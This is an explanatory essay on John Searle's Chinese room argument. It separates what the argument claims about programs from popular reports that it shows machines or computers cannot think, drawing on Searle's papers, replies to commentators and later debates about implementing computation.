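# What the Chinese Room Argument Does and Does Not Claim About Machines and Computers

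## The Chinese room argument and the view it attacks

The Chinese room argument, in the philosophy of mind, is about whether running a computer program is enough to give something understanding or a mind. The American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) published it in 1980. He imagined himself alone in a room, following written rules for matching Chinese characters with other Chinese characters. His answers to questions in Chinese look like a native speaker's, but he understands none of them. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough, by itself, to give anything an understanding of Chinese, or a mind.

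Searle taught at the University of California, Berkeley, and wrote mainly about language, the mind and society. Daily Nous' *John Searle (1932-2025)* lists books by him from *Speech Acts* (1969) to a theory of perception (2015), and none of them is about computing. In *Interview with John Searle*, a 1987 conversation, he told Krajewski that he had to lecture at Yale and knew nothing about the research there. He bought a book, read it on the plane, and thought of the Chinese room sometime between cocktails and dinner.

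### Schank's story program

At Yale, Roger Schank and his colleagues in artificial intelligence (AI) were writing programs that answered questions about short stories. Searle's example is a story about a man who orders a hamburger in a restaurant, gets one burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying or leaving a tip. If asked whether the man ate the hamburger, readers will say no, although the story doesn't tell them. People infer this from what they know about restaurants, and Schank's group wanted a program to do the same.

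Their program SAM (Script Applier Mechanism) did it with a "script", a stored description of a routine situation. Wendy Lehnert's *What Makes SAM Run?* reproduces one of its sessions. In the story, a hostess seats John at a restaurant and hands him a menu. A waiter comes to the table, and John orders lobster, gets it quickly, leaves a large tip and goes. SAM's output included details that aren't in the story. When asked who brought the lobster, it printed that the waiter did. It also printed that John paid the bill, and it printed "Probably" when asked whether he enjoyed the lobster.

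SAM's restaurant script holds the expected order of events (sitting down, getting a menu, ordering, eating, paying, leaving) and a default for each detail that a story leaves open, so a waiter brings the check unless the text names someone else. To answer "why" questions, SAM uses a fixed chart of goals. Getting a menu is below ordering in the chart, so when asked why the hostess gave John a menu, SAM finds the next goal and prints "So John could order." Lehnert acknowledged that the program had no such structure to use outside a script.

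Schank and Abelson (1975), in *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge*, described their program SAM as "capable of using scripts to understand", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* quotes a similar sentence that Schank wrote in 1978. They may not have meant "understand" literally. People also say that an automatic door "knows" when to open, and Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, did not object to this, since nobody means it literally. He objected to the claim that computers literally understand, and he cited Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, as claiming that computers have exactly the kind of cognition that human beings have. In a footnote he added that he was not attributing the literal claim to Schank. He chose Schank's work because he knew it best, and he thought the same argument would apply to any computer simulation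 of human mental life.

### Strong AI and weak AI

Searle called the literal claim "strong AI" and contrasted it with "weak AI". According to weak AI, the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind because it lets researchers state their hypotheses exactly and test them. Searle had no objection to this use of computers, which he later compared to using computer models to study the weather. According to strong AI, a computer with the right program "really is a mind" that literally understands, and its program explains how people understand.

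Searle's term "strong AI" concerns whether a computer understands, not how capable it is, though present-day writers often use the term for a system as capable as a human being. Someone could expect computers to outdo people at every task and still reject strong AI in Searle's sense, by holding that the computers would understand nothing.

A program, in this definition, is a set of rules for manipulating symbols, and the rules do not specify what material must carry them out. In Alan Turing's early theory of computers, the symbols were 0s and 1s, and a rule might be to print a 0, move one square to the left and erase a 1. To implement a program (Searle also writes "run" and "instantiate") is to be a physical system that carries out its rules. Silicon chips can do this, but Searle points out that old beer cans wired together and powered by windmills could too, as could a roll of toilet paper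 and a pile of small stones, in a design by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum.

A person can also carry out a program, and the Chinese room depends on that. Turing had already described a "paper machine" in 1948, a chess program written in plain English for a person to carry out by hand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this person need not know how to play chess, or even that the marks on the paper are chess moves.

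Strong AI is a thesis about a *sufficient condition*, meaning something that guarantees a result whenever it is present. Being a square, for example, is sufficient for having four sides but not necessary, since other shapes have four sides too. In 1990 Searle restated strong AI as the view that implementing the right program, with the right inputs and outputs, is sufficient for having mental states. John McCarthy, an AI pioneer who had written that even thermostats can be said to have beliefs, copied that sentence into his *Notes for Chinese Room symposium*. A supporter of strong AI therefore has to hold that a suitably programmed computer *must* be thinking, not just that it might be, because on this view running the program is all there is to thinking.

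### Inside the room

Searle proposed that one way to test a theory of the mind is to ask what it would be like if one's own mind worked as the theory claims. If the program produces understanding, he can run it himself and see whether he understands anything new as a result.

Searle imagines himself locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing. As in real life, he knows no Chinese and could not even tell Chinese writing from Japanese writing or meaningless squiggles. He then receives a second batch, with rules in English for correlating it with the first. The rules identify each symbol entirely by its shape, so he can follow them without knowing what anything means. A third batch arrives with more English rules that tell him which shapes to hand back in response to which shapes in that batch.

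The people outside have names for all these things, but he does not know the names. The parts correspond to those of a computer running a program like SAM.

| In the room | What the people outside call it | In the computer |
|---|---|---|
| First batch of Chinese writing | The script | Stored background knowledge |
| Second batch | The story | Input |
| Third batch | The questions | Further input |
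| Rules in English | The program | The program |
| Symbols he hands back | The answers | Output |
| Searle | | The device that carries out the program |

After a while he becomes so quick with the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He would pass the Turing test, according to which a computer has a human ability if an expert cannot distinguish its performance from that of a human who has it. In a simpler 1990 version of the story, the symbols that come in form a question about his favorite color. He looks up the shapes and hands back symbols meaning that he likes blue best but is also fond of green, without knowing that anyone has asked him about colors.

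The 1980 version also contains a comparison that short retellings tend to omit. The people outside the room give Searle stories and questions in English as well, and he answers those in the ordinary way. His answers in the two languages look equally good from outside, even though he understands the English words and is only matching shapes in Chinese. The quality of the answers therefore cannot be what makes the two cases different.

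Searle then applied the example to strong AI's first claim, that a suitably programmed computer understands the stories. He thought it obvious that he understands none of the Chinese stories. He argued that a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so it does not understand them either, at least not by running the program. Many critics agree about the man but deny that this settles the matter for the computer, or for the whole system of man, rules and paper. Searle was more guarded about the second claim, that the program explains human understanding. He argued that the program cannot be a sufficient explanation, because it runs in the room without any understanding. He saw no reason to believe that rules of this kind play some part when a person understands English, but he admitted that he had not shown this to be false and left it open as an empirical possibility.

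### The derivation of 1990

Ten years later Searle restated the argument for the general reader. Searle, in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, an article in the January 1990 issue of *Scientific American*, reduced it to three premises, which he called axioms, and a conclusion:

1. Computer programs are formal (syntactic).
2. Human minds have mental contents (semantics).
3. Syntax by itself is neither constitutive of nor sufficient for semantics.
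4. Therefore programs are neither constitutive of nor sufficient for minds.

Here, "formal" and "syntactic" both mean concerned only with the shapes and order of symbols. A program is formal because its rules apply to symbols regardless of what they stand for. If someone asks a computer for the sum of 2 and 2, it prints "4" by following rules that don't depend on that symbol standing for a number.

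Semantics is meaning, or content. When Searle thinks about the last presidential election, words go through his mind, and they are about the election because he attaches meanings to them. In 1980 he had discussed this in terms of *intentionality*, philosophers' word for the way mental states are about something. The word covers far more than intending to do things. A belief that it is raining and a desire for lunch both have intentionality, but a vague anxiety about nothing in particular does not.

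The room supports the third premise. The man has all the syntax but still lacks the semantics, so syntax does not guarantee semantics. ("Constitutive" adds that meaning does not *consist in* syntax either.) Searle also supported the premise by extending the story. In the extended version, the man gets bored and decides to treat the symbols as chess moves, while a woman looking in through the window finds that she can read them as stock-market predictions. The rules and the shuffling do not change, and they fit the Chinese, chess and stock-market readings equally well. Searle inferred that the symbols have no meaning of their own.

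The article does not make it quite clear how much the third premise depends on the room. Searle wrote that the room demonstrates the premise, but he also wrote that the premise is at one level true by definition, and he later called it a logical truth. If it is a logical truth, the room merely helps people to see it. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland, whose reply appeared in the same issue, accused him of assuming what he had to prove. For anyone who shares their suspicion, the room has to serve as evidence, so it matters a good deal whether the case really shows what Searle thought it did. Most readers do seem to take it as evidence. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, the thought experiment is usually understood as support for the third premise.

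The conclusion is also broader than the story, because it covers minds in general, while the man in the room lacks only an understanding of Chinese. Searle made this step in one sentence, saying that the same is true of perception, thinking and other forms of cognition. A reader could accept that the man doesn't understand Chinese and still want more argument for this step. Searle then added a fourth axiom, that brains cause minds, and drew from it some conclusions about what any other thinking system would need. The case against strong AI does not depend on that axiom.

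### What people report, and what Searle denied

The conclusion of the derivation is about programs and what they are enough for, and it contains neither the word "machine" nor the word "computer". Yet many people retell the argument as showing that machines, or computers, cannot think. When Searle died in September 2025, Semafor's *‘Chinese room’ philosopher John Searle dies* (2025) presented the argument as a case that AI could never be conscious. The subheading of the Guardian's obituary, which David (2025) reposted on a philosophy blog in *John Searle obituary*, credits the thought experiment with rebutting the idea that computers can think as humans do. Even a specialist source, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, presents the argument in its overview as meant to show that digital computers cannot understand language or think, "now or in the future". A later section explains that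 Searle was not trying to show that no machine can think, since he held that brains are machines.

Searle wrote in 1980 that machines can obviously think, because human beings are machines and they think. In 1990 he denied having tried to prove that "a computer cannot think". He argued that the brain is a computer if the term is defined broadly enough, and brains think.

Some critics hold that passages in Searle's own text support reading the argument as a claim about computers. In the 1980 paper, he wrote that the programmed computer understands what a car or an adding machine understands, which is nothing at all. He also wrote that the computer has "a syntax but no semantics", without adding a qualification about programs. Searle reported that the Churchlands took him to deny that computers might turn out to think, and he replied that they had not quite understood the issues.

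## Checking a claim about machines

Near the end of the 1980 paper, Searle remarked that machines can obviously think. He was asking whether a machine could think, a question he called an old chestnut, and he then changed the question three times.

| Question | Searle's answer | His reason |
|---|---|---|
| Could a machine think? | Yes | Human beings are machines, and they think |
| Could a man-made machine think? | Yes, if people can build one with a nervous system sufficiently like ours | Duplicating the causes exactly would duplicate the effects |
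| Could a digital computer think? | Yes, if the term covers anything that fits the description of running a program | Human beings fit that description, and they think |
| Could something think solely because it is a computer with the right program? | No | Manipulating symbols does not, by itself, give them any meaning |

Searle thought the question about having the right program was the one to ask. He added that people usually confuse it with one or more of the others.

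The four questions are easy to confuse because they are all about whether something could think. One thinking machine is enough to answer "Could a machine think?" with "yes", and Searle offers human beings as examples. The question about programs is whether running the right one guarantees thinking, so one failure is enough for a "no", and Searle offers the man in the room. The two answers are compatible because some machines can think even if running a program isn't enough to make something think.

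Searle had made the same distinction a little earlier in the paper. He understands English but not Chinese, so he must have something with English that he lacks with Chinese, and he asked why people couldn't give that something to a machine. He saw no reason in principle why they couldn't. He thought there were strong arguments against it only for a machine whose operation is defined solely as running a program.

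Searle's wording in this passage contributes to the misreading, though. In the sentence before the question, he assumes that "the machine" understands neither English nor Chinese, meaning the programmed computer. Two sentences later, he counts the human body as a machine. The 1980 paper never defines the word. A reader who pictures an office computer throughout could easily conclude that Searle denied that machines can understand.

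### Four things to check

The differences between Searle's questions suggest four things to look for in any report of the argument:

1. What supposedly lacks thought? Searle's conclusion does not pick out a class of objects, such as machines. It concerns running a program, and what that is enough for.
2. On what ground? Searle's ground is that programs are formal.
3. How strong is the claim? Searle claims that running a program does not guarantee thought. He does not claim that whatever runs a program fails to think.
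4. Which mental property is at issue? In the story, it is understanding Chinese.

The mental property is harder to identify than the rest, because Searle used several terms for it. The room example is about understanding, the abstract of the 1980 paper is about intentionality, and the questions near the end are about thinking. Searle said in a footnote that understanding something usually means both having certain mental states and getting it right, but that only having the states mattered to his argument.

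Searle later spoke more of consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his 2010 restatement that running a program is not sufficient for "consciousness or intentionality", and comments that the original argument does not directly support this shift. Someone might hold, for example, that a program can create understanding without creating consciousness. It might also be possible to build a robot that is as conscious as a dog but understands no language.

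The AI researcher Robert Wilensky observed in 1980 that the thought experiment works just as well for a vague anxiety, which has no intentionality. He thought this showed that the argument had nothing to do with intentionality in particular. Searle replied that he could have used pains, tickles or anxiety, but preferred to attack strong AI where its supporters thought it strongest. A report that uses the word "consciousness" therefore fits Searle's later statements but goes beyond his 1980 story, and a reader may fairly ask for the extra step in the argument.

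"Machines cannot think" mostly fails this check. It is about machines, while Searle's conclusion is about programs. "Cannot" rules out every machine, but Searle said only that running a program is not enough. The sentence also gives no reason, so readers will supply their own, perhaps that machines are made of metal or have no souls, neither of which was Searle's reason. The word "think" is fine, since Searle used it himself. A sentence that passes is "Running a program is not enough, by itself, to make a machine think, because a program deals only with the shapes and order of symbols."

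### Why the brain is a machine

Searle opened his 1990 article by asking whether a machine can think, and this time he defined a machine, as "a physical system capable of performing certain functions". He asked what else anyone could mean by the word. Human beings are physical systems that can do many things, including think, so by this definition they are machines, though "of a special biological kind", and so are their brains. The definition does not require that somebody built the machine, that it contains no living tissue, or that it follows a program.

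Searle had been working towards this definition for some years. In *Beer Cans & Meat Machines*, the second of his 1984 Reith lectures on BBC radio, Searle (1984) said only that we are all machines "in one sense" and described the stuff inside our heads as a meat machine. The book chapter based on the lecture, *Can Computers Think?*, defines that sense in nearly the same words he used in 1990. In an interview with Almond (2009), Searle gave the definition again and applied it both to the whole person and to the brain, a smaller machine inside the larger one.

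Given this definition, Searle could not have held that machines cannot think. Brains are machines, so anyone who attributes that claim to him, using "machine" as he did, also attributes to him the view that people don't think.

### "Only a machine could think"

Searle also made a stronger statement in the abstract of the 1980 paper and again in its closing paragraphs. He wrote that *only* a machine could think, and only a very special kind of machine, such as a brain or something with the same power to produce mental states. This means that everything that thinks is a machine, which is consistent with there being machines that don't think, such as refrigerators.

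Searle meant the statement as a criticism of strong AI. He argued that strong AI explains little about thinking because it is a theory about programs, and programs are not machines. As Searle understood the theory, even an immaterial mind of the kind Descartes believed in, or Hegel's world spirit, could run the program. The popular report therefore has the dispute nearly backwards. Searle complained that proponents of strong AI paid too little attention to machines, especially the brain, the one machine that everybody knows can think.

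In 2009 Searle told Almond, paradoxically, that the computer's problem is that "it is not enough of a machine". He meant that *computation* is not a machine process. He went on to say that the computer you buy in a store is a machine just as the brain is, with operations that we can describe in terms of energy transfers. But computation is an abstract mathematical process that people have found ways to carry out in machines. Thinking, in his view, is something that a machine does in the way that a stomach digests.

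Grover Maxwell, a philosopher at the University of Minnesota, wrote one of the commentaries that appeared with the 1980 paper. He agreed with Searle on nearly everything, but he pointed out that "only a machine could think" seems to depend on two premises that Searle had not stated:

- Intentional states always have causes that produce them.
- Any network of causes and effects is a machine, as long as it is sufficiently organized and complete (Maxwell left the exact condition open).

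By the premise about causes, every belief results from a network of causes and effects. By the premise about networks, that network is a machine if it is organized enough. The conclusion is that wherever there is a belief, there is a machine that produced it. Maxwell accepted both premises and the conclusion for the purposes of his commentary.

Maxwell's premise about networks does not require the network to be physical. An immaterial soul whose states caused one another in an orderly way would therefore seem to count as a machine, and "only a machine could think" would then rule out very little. Searle's 1990 definition excludes such a soul because it requires a physical system, but the conclusion then needs a further premise, that only physical things can produce mental states.

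The Chinese room does not supply that premise, and Searle more or less admitted this in 1980. Another commentator, the neurophysiologist John Eccles, believed that the mind and the brain are separate things that act on each other. Searle rejected this view but agreed that his own arguments against strong AI did not by themselves rule it out. Someone who sides with Eccles can therefore accept everything the Chinese room is supposed to show about programs and still say that no machine thinks, on the ground that a person is more than a machine. So the Chinese room argument does not settle whether machines can think. When Searle answered that they can, he was relying on his view that the brain, a physical thing, produces the mind.

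### Leibniz's mill

Gottfried Leibniz (1646–1716) did argue that machines cannot have perceptions. His argument is in section 17 of his *Monadology*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes as the first of four forerunners of the Chinese room. Leibniz imagines a machine built to think, feel and perceive, enlarged in proportion until a person could walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would find only parts that work on one another, and nothing to explain a perception. Leibniz concludes that we must look for perception in a simple substance, not in a compound or a machine.

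In both thought experiments, a system behaves as if it had a mind, and someone goes inside and fails to find one. The visitor to the mill only looks at the parts, but the man in the room does the work himself, so he can report whether doing it makes him understand anything.

The four-part check shows a larger difference between Leibniz and Searle. Leibniz holds that nothing made of working parts has perception, because shapes and motions can never explain a perception. The encyclopedia summarizes his position as the claim that *physical states* are neither sufficient for mental states nor constitutive of them. Searle concluded the same about *programs* in 1990. "Machines cannot think" would be a reasonable short summary of Leibniz's position, at least if perceiving counts as thinking.

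Searle could not accept the mill argument, because it applies to brains too. The encyclopedia's example is a brain so large that a visitor could walk between the neurons. At best, the visitor would see squirts of neurotransmitters (the chemicals that carry signals between neurons), and nothing to explain the experience of understanding a sentence. In his 1980 response to commentators, Searle wrote that he did not know how the brain produces mental phenomena, and that apparently nobody else did, but he thought it fairly evident that it does produce them. On this view, the visitor's failure to find an explanation shows only that people don't yet know how brains work.

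A critic could object that people may not yet know how running a program produces understanding, either. Searle replied that a program has no unknown causal powers to discover. Physical phenomena such as electromagnetic radiation have causal properties, and some physical phenomena might have causal powers that nobody knows about yet. Symbols and programs, Searle wrote in 1990, are purely abstract and have no physical properties of their own. This explains why he treated the two cases differently, but it will not satisfy opponents who think that the right symbol manipulation simply *is* understanding, since they aren't looking for an unknown causal power.

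### Whether the "yes" is too cheap

If refrigerators, stomachs and people are all machines, then machines can think, because people can. But those who ask whether machines can think usually want to know about the devices that people build, and they learn nothing about those devices from this answer.

Searle agreed in the 1984 lecture that there are "trivially" machines that can think, and said that this wasn't the question that had really bothered anyone. His opponents Churchland and Churchland (1990), in *Could a Machine Think?*, called the broad question old and vague. They welcomed the question that had replaced it by the early 1950s, which was whether a machine could think if it manipulated physical symbols according to structure-sensitive rules (roughly, rules that depend on how the symbols are put together). In the same issue of *Scientific American*, Searle also wrote that the question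 of whether a machine could think had taken on a completely different meaning in recent decades.

The two replacements differ slightly. The Churchlands ask whether a machine that follows such rules could think, while Searle asks whether it could think *just by virtue of* implementing a program. A machine might follow the rules and think for some other reason, a possibility Searle expressly allowed when he spoke to Almond in 2009. He could therefore answer "yes" to the Churchlands' question as they worded it and "no" to his own. Leaving out "just by virtue of" is enough to cause the same confusion he had complained of in 1980.

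Searle's separate answer about man-made machines is more relevant to what people usually want to know. In 1980 he imagined an artificial nervous system with neurons, axons and dendrites. In his 1984 lecture, he imagined a molecule-for-molecule copy of a human being. He called the "yes" trivial in this case too, at least in principle, and said that the copy would be "a surrogate human being". From these first examples, someone wondering about electronic devices learns little more than that people can think.

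Searle's other statements about man-made machines go further. In the 1980 paper, he allowed that people might produce consciousness and intentionality using different chemical principles from those in human beings, and he called this an empirical question, to be settled by observation and experiment. In the 1990 article, he wrote that, for all anyone knew, it might be possible or impossible to make a thinking machine out of silicon chips or vacuum tubes. In 2009 he considered a machine that was man-made in the way that commercial computers are and had no biological components. He told Almond that there was "no obstacle whatever in principle" to building a thinking machine.

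The reason Searle gave in 2009, that human beings are thinking machines, supports less than he seems to have wanted. It shows that a machine can think. But human beings have biological components, so they are not evidence that something without any could think. His more cautious statement in 1990, that nobody knows yet, fits his arguments better.

The objection does apply to anyone who gives only "yes" as Searle's opinion of AI. "Searle believed that machines can think" is true, but it leaves out programs, and many readers would take it to mean that he expected their computers to start thinking. To report his view of built devices fairly, a writer needs to say both that people might or might not be able to build a thinking machine out of something like silicon, and that if they did, running a program would not be enough by itself to explain why it could think.

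### How Searle answered misreadings

Searle made his main concessions in his response to the commentators, which was published with the original paper, so they were not a later softening in the face of criticism or better computers. He accused Zenon Pylyshyn, a cognitive scientist, of misstating the argument. Searle said he had offered no proof that a system of integrated circuit chips couldn't have intentionality, and that this was an empirical question. He added that Pylyshyn was not the only one with this misunderstanding. He also mentioned silicon as a substance that might or might not turn out to do the job of damaged brain tissue.

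Another commentator, Martin Ringle, took Searle to be arguing that a computer made of anything but living matter could not even simulate the nervous system. Searle replied that this was "not even remotely close" to his claim. He thought that anything could be formally simulated, and that whether a particular simulation also duplicated the causes was an empirical question. Schank, whose story program had given Searle his example, thought Searle wanted to call all of AI into question. Searle said he was all in favor of weak AI, and agreed that a program that could give the right answers about Chinese stories would be a great achievement.

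The same kind of misreading can appear beside a correction. The introduction to Almond's interview describes Searle as well known for criticizing the idea that AI research will lead to conscious machines. A few lines later, having just explained that by thinking he means conscious thought, Searle says that nothing in principle prevents people from building a machine that thinks.

Whether the introduction is wrong depends on what "AI research" covers. In 1980 Searle discussed a reply he had heard at Berkeley, that people will eventually build devices with whatever causal processes a mind needs, and that those devices will be artificial intelligence. His only objection was that this changed strong AI from a precise thesis about programs into a name for whatever artificially produces a mind. The introduction therefore misrepresents his view if AI research includes building such devices. If the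 term covers only writing programs, the introduction is close to his view, though it would be more accurate to say that he criticized the idea that programs *by themselves* will lead to conscious machines.

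## Checking a claim about computers

"Computers cannot think" misstates the Chinese room argument, as "machines cannot think" does. The error is easier to miss because computers run programs and Searle wrote about them at length. But a computer is also a physical object. A laptop has a weight, a temperature and a fan, none of which is part of its program. Searle concludes that computing is not enough for thinking, so his conclusion applies to the laptop only insofar as it computes.

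Searle marked this limit with short phrases that are easy to leave out. In 1990 he wrote that computers, "qua computers", are devices for manipulating symbols (*qua* is Latin for "insofar as they are"). In a 1999 summary, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he wrote that no computer, "qua computer", has anything that the man in the room lacks.

In a March 1990 book review for The New York Review of Books, the biologist John Maynard Smith took Searle to believe that computers would lack consciousness because they are made of transistors rather than neurons. Searle replied in a letter that his result was that implementing a program does not by itself guarantee any mental contents, not that "a computer can't be conscious". Maynard Smith accepted that he had attributed the wrong view to Searle.

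### What "formally defined" means

In 1980 Searle described his target as the thesis that mental processes are "computational processes over formally defined elements". The standard model of such a process is Turing's. He imagined a device with a tape divided into squares and a head that reads one square at a time. Each instruction gives a condition, and an action to carry out if the condition holds. Here is a complete program for a very simple device of this kind:

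- If the square contains a 0, change it to a 1 and move one square to the right.
- If the square contains a 1, change it to a 0 and move one square to the right.
- If the square is blank, stop.

If the head starts at the left end of 0110, it will turn the string into 1001 and stop. (Most Turing machines also have several internal states, so that they can treat the same symbol differently at different times.)

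The rules do not specify what the symbols are made of. The device only has to be able to distinguish a 0, a 1 and a blank, and to change a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. Ink on paper would work, and so would a row of coins, with heads as 0 and tails as 1, and a person who turns over each coin. The rules do not specify what the symbols mean, either. The string 0110 could stand for the number six or for someone's answers to four yes-or-no questions, and the device would do the same thing with it in either case.

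*Computational Implementation* (2016) describes computational models as abstract entities that have no location in space or time. Some physical system has to carry out the computation, but many kinds of system can, which philosophers call multiple realization. A silicon chip uses different voltages as the 0s and 1s, a system of pipes can use the presence or absence of water, and a person can use written marks. In one of Searle's variations on the room, the man opens and closes valves in an elaborate set of water pipes until the Chinese answers come out at the far end. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), Searle collected odder proposals from other writers, including gates that a cat pulls open by straining at its leash and a group of pigeons trained to peck as a Turing machine.

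A carburetor, like a computer, can be made from more than one material, such as brass or steel. But Searle pointed out that a carburetor has to produce a certain physical effect, which is why nobody says you can make one out of pigeons. The definition of a computer requires only that people can assign 0s and 1s to the thing's states, and that the states change according to the rules. Pigeons can run the same program as silicon, so the program cannot guarantee any further effect that silicon might have and pigeons lack.

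In 2010 Searle put the point more technically, in a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia. He wrote that "same implemented program" defines an equivalence class, which we specify without regard to any particular physical realization. An equivalence class is a group of things that count as the same in some respect, such as all people born on a Tuesday. The chip, the pipes and the man belong to the same class if they run the same program. Searle added that this specification necessarily leaves out the brain's biological powers to cause cognition.

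Things in a group can have properties that the group's definition leaves out. People born on a Tuesday have heights, for example, although the definition of that group does not mention height. Similarly, something that runs a program may well understand Chinese, as a Chinese speaker's brain does, but running a program does not guarantee understanding.

### From voltages to symbols, and from symbols to meanings

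Assigning 0s and 1s to a physical device involves a choice, even for a single electronic component. In *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation*, Fresco, Artiga and Wolf describe a gate that works with a low range of voltages (1 to 4 volts) and a high range (5 to 9 volts). Its output is high only when both inputs are high.

| Voltages in | Voltage out | If high counts as 1 | If high counts as 0 |
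|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| **Function** | | AND | OR |

AND gives 1 only when both inputs are 1, and OR gives 1 when at least one input is 1. Without any physical change, the gate computes AND if high voltage counts as 1, and OR if high voltage counts as 0. Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, credits the example to Block and Sprevak and calls the phenomenon computational indeterminacy.

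What a gate computes can also depend on where we divide the voltages. Suppose another gate has three levels. Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. The gate computes AND if we count medium as 0, along with low, and OR if we count medium as 1, along with high. In *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir argue that philosophers have conflated two phenomena here, one of which concerns how we group a system's physical states.

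With the gate, the same voltages can be read as different symbols. Searle's example of chess moves and stock-market predictions, from the first section, is about the later step of giving those symbols a meaning. Nobody in that example doubts which symbols the man has or which rules he is following, only what the symbols mean.

Searle holds that a computer's physics does not settle which symbols it is processing, and that the symbols do not settle what they are about. An engineer might reject the first claim and still accept the second, which is the only one the Chinese room argument needs. Someone who reports the argument as showing that computers don't really compute has confused it with one Searle made ten years later.

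The chess example also supports a weaker conclusion than Searle's. It makes a good case that a program does not fix what its symbols mean, but he concluded that the symbols have no meaning of their own. Georges Rey, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, replied that the symbols in a computation can and usually do have meanings, although those meanings play no part in specifying the computation. On this view, something other than the program, such as a symbol's causal connections to things in the world, could give the symbol a meaning however an onlooker chose to read it.

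### Why Searle called the brain a digital computer

At the end of the 1980 paper, Searle responded to the hope that the brain might turn out to be a digital computer by writing that of course it is, since everything is. He counted anything as a digital computer if people can correctly describe it, at some level, as running a program. He said much the same about his stomach, which an observer could treat as processing information because it takes things in, transforms them and passes them on.

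In this very broad sense, "computers cannot think" is plainly false. But this does not support strong AI, because a description that fits the stomach as well as it fits the brain cannot explain why the brain has a mind and the stomach doesn't.

Few people use the word "computer" so broadly, and Maynard Smith objected to this use in his reply in The New York Review of Books. He agreed that a computer can simulate digestion, but argued that this doesn't make the digestive tract a computer, since nobody can use it to simulate the weather or an airplane landing. The philosopher David Chalmers likewise thought that a computer must at least be programmable. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (2012), which he wrote in 1993, he doubted that the brain clearly meets this condition. He thought this mattered little, because his concern was whether the brain carries out the right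 computations.

If "computer" means a programmable device, brains may not be computers, so "brains are computers" no longer refutes the popular report. But the report still overstates Searle's argument. He concludes that such a device would not think just because of its program, and it might think for some other reason.

### "Is the Brain a Digital Computer?"

On March 30, 1990, two months after his *Scientific American* article came out, Searle gave a presidential address to the American Philosophical Association's Pacific Division on whether the brain is a digital computer. He separated this question from two others. He said that the mind is not a computer program, citing the Chinese room, and that a digital computer can simulate the brain's operations in the sense in which it can simulate the weather. He called the view that the brain is a digital computer "cognitivism" and distinguished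 it from strong AI, because someone could hold that the brain computes and also that there is more to having a mind than computing.

Searle began by arguing that nearly everything computes under the standard definition of computation, if all it requires is that we can assign 0s and 1s to something. By that definition, the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules matched the structure of the program. If the wall was big enough, it was also running every other program, including any that the brain runs.

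Searle thought that a stricter definition could probably block this result. Preston distinguishes this result from a second argument, which Searle considered more fundamental. The second argument is that syntax is not a physical feature like mass, because a physical state is a 0 or a 1 only relative to someone who treats it that way. Searle compared computers with chairs. People might find chair-shaped objects in nature, but an object functions as a chair only if someone uses it or regards it as one. He concluded that scientists could not discover that the brain is a computer in the way they discovered that the heart is a pump.

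A store-bought computer does not raise this difficulty, because its users supply the interpretation. But Searle asked who the user would be if the brain were a computer. According to many theories of vision, the brain produces a description of the scene in front of the eyes. Searle objected that there is nobody inside the head to read it, and he thought such theories implicitly relied on a homunculus, a little man in the head. We could also describe a nail as computing how far to go into a board from the force of the hammer, but this would not help us understand hammering.

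In the address, Searle changed one part of his 1980 position. He had called the brain a digital computer as a matter of course, and had assumed that calling a computer's operations syntactic was unproblematic. He now said that this assumption was a mistake, and that he should have seen the new argument ten years earlier. He still allowed that people can describe the brain as a computer, but denied that this description could report an intrinsic fact about the brain, as "the heart pumps blood" does about the heart. In his letter to The New York Review of Books, he wrote that the Chinese room showed that semantics is not intrinsic to syntax, while the new argument was that syntax is not intrinsic to physics.

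### Whether a wall can run WordStar

Chalmers replied that a system implements a computation only if its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure. We match the system's physical states with the states in the program. Then, wherever the program leads from state A to state B, a physical state matched with A must reliably cause the system to move into one matched with B. This must hold even for steps that don't occur on a particular run. When the person with the coins runs the program above on a row of heads, she never uses the rule for tails, but she would have followed it if a tail had come up.

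The wall fails this test. Someone could match its molecules with a run of WordStar after the fact, but nothing ensures that the molecules would have moved as WordStar requires if a user had pressed a different key. Chalmers also estimated how hard the test is to pass by chance. A system with 1,000 parts, each with 10 possible states, has 10<sup>1000</sup> overall states, and each must lead reliably to the right next one. The chance that an arbitrary match between a physical system and the program would meet all these conditions is less than one in (10<sup>1000</sup>) to the power 10<sup>1000</sup>.

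Simpler programs are easier to find in ordinary objects. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had argued that a rock runs every finite automaton, a simple program with a fixed number of states. A rock's condition in each minute from 12:00 to 12:07 can be treated as a separate state. If the first, third, fifth and seventh count as A, and the others as B, the rock has run through ABABABA. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, objected that the rock might have done something else if conditions around it had been slightly different. But he found that much of the argument still works with a small change, because any object that contains a reliable clock and a dial that stays where it is put implements every finite automaton that takes no input. He concluded that automata of this kind are too simple to model the mind, and that a better model would have many parts that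 affect one another.

This deals with the wall, but Searle had already said that a better definition might do that. His more fundamental argument was that computing depends on an observer. Chalmers granted that a system can implement many computations at once and that our interests determine which ones we care about, but he held that whether it implements any given one is an objective matter. Egan similarly holds, in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, that a device's computational identity comes from facts about its causes and effects, even though people can interpret it as an AND gate or an OR gate.

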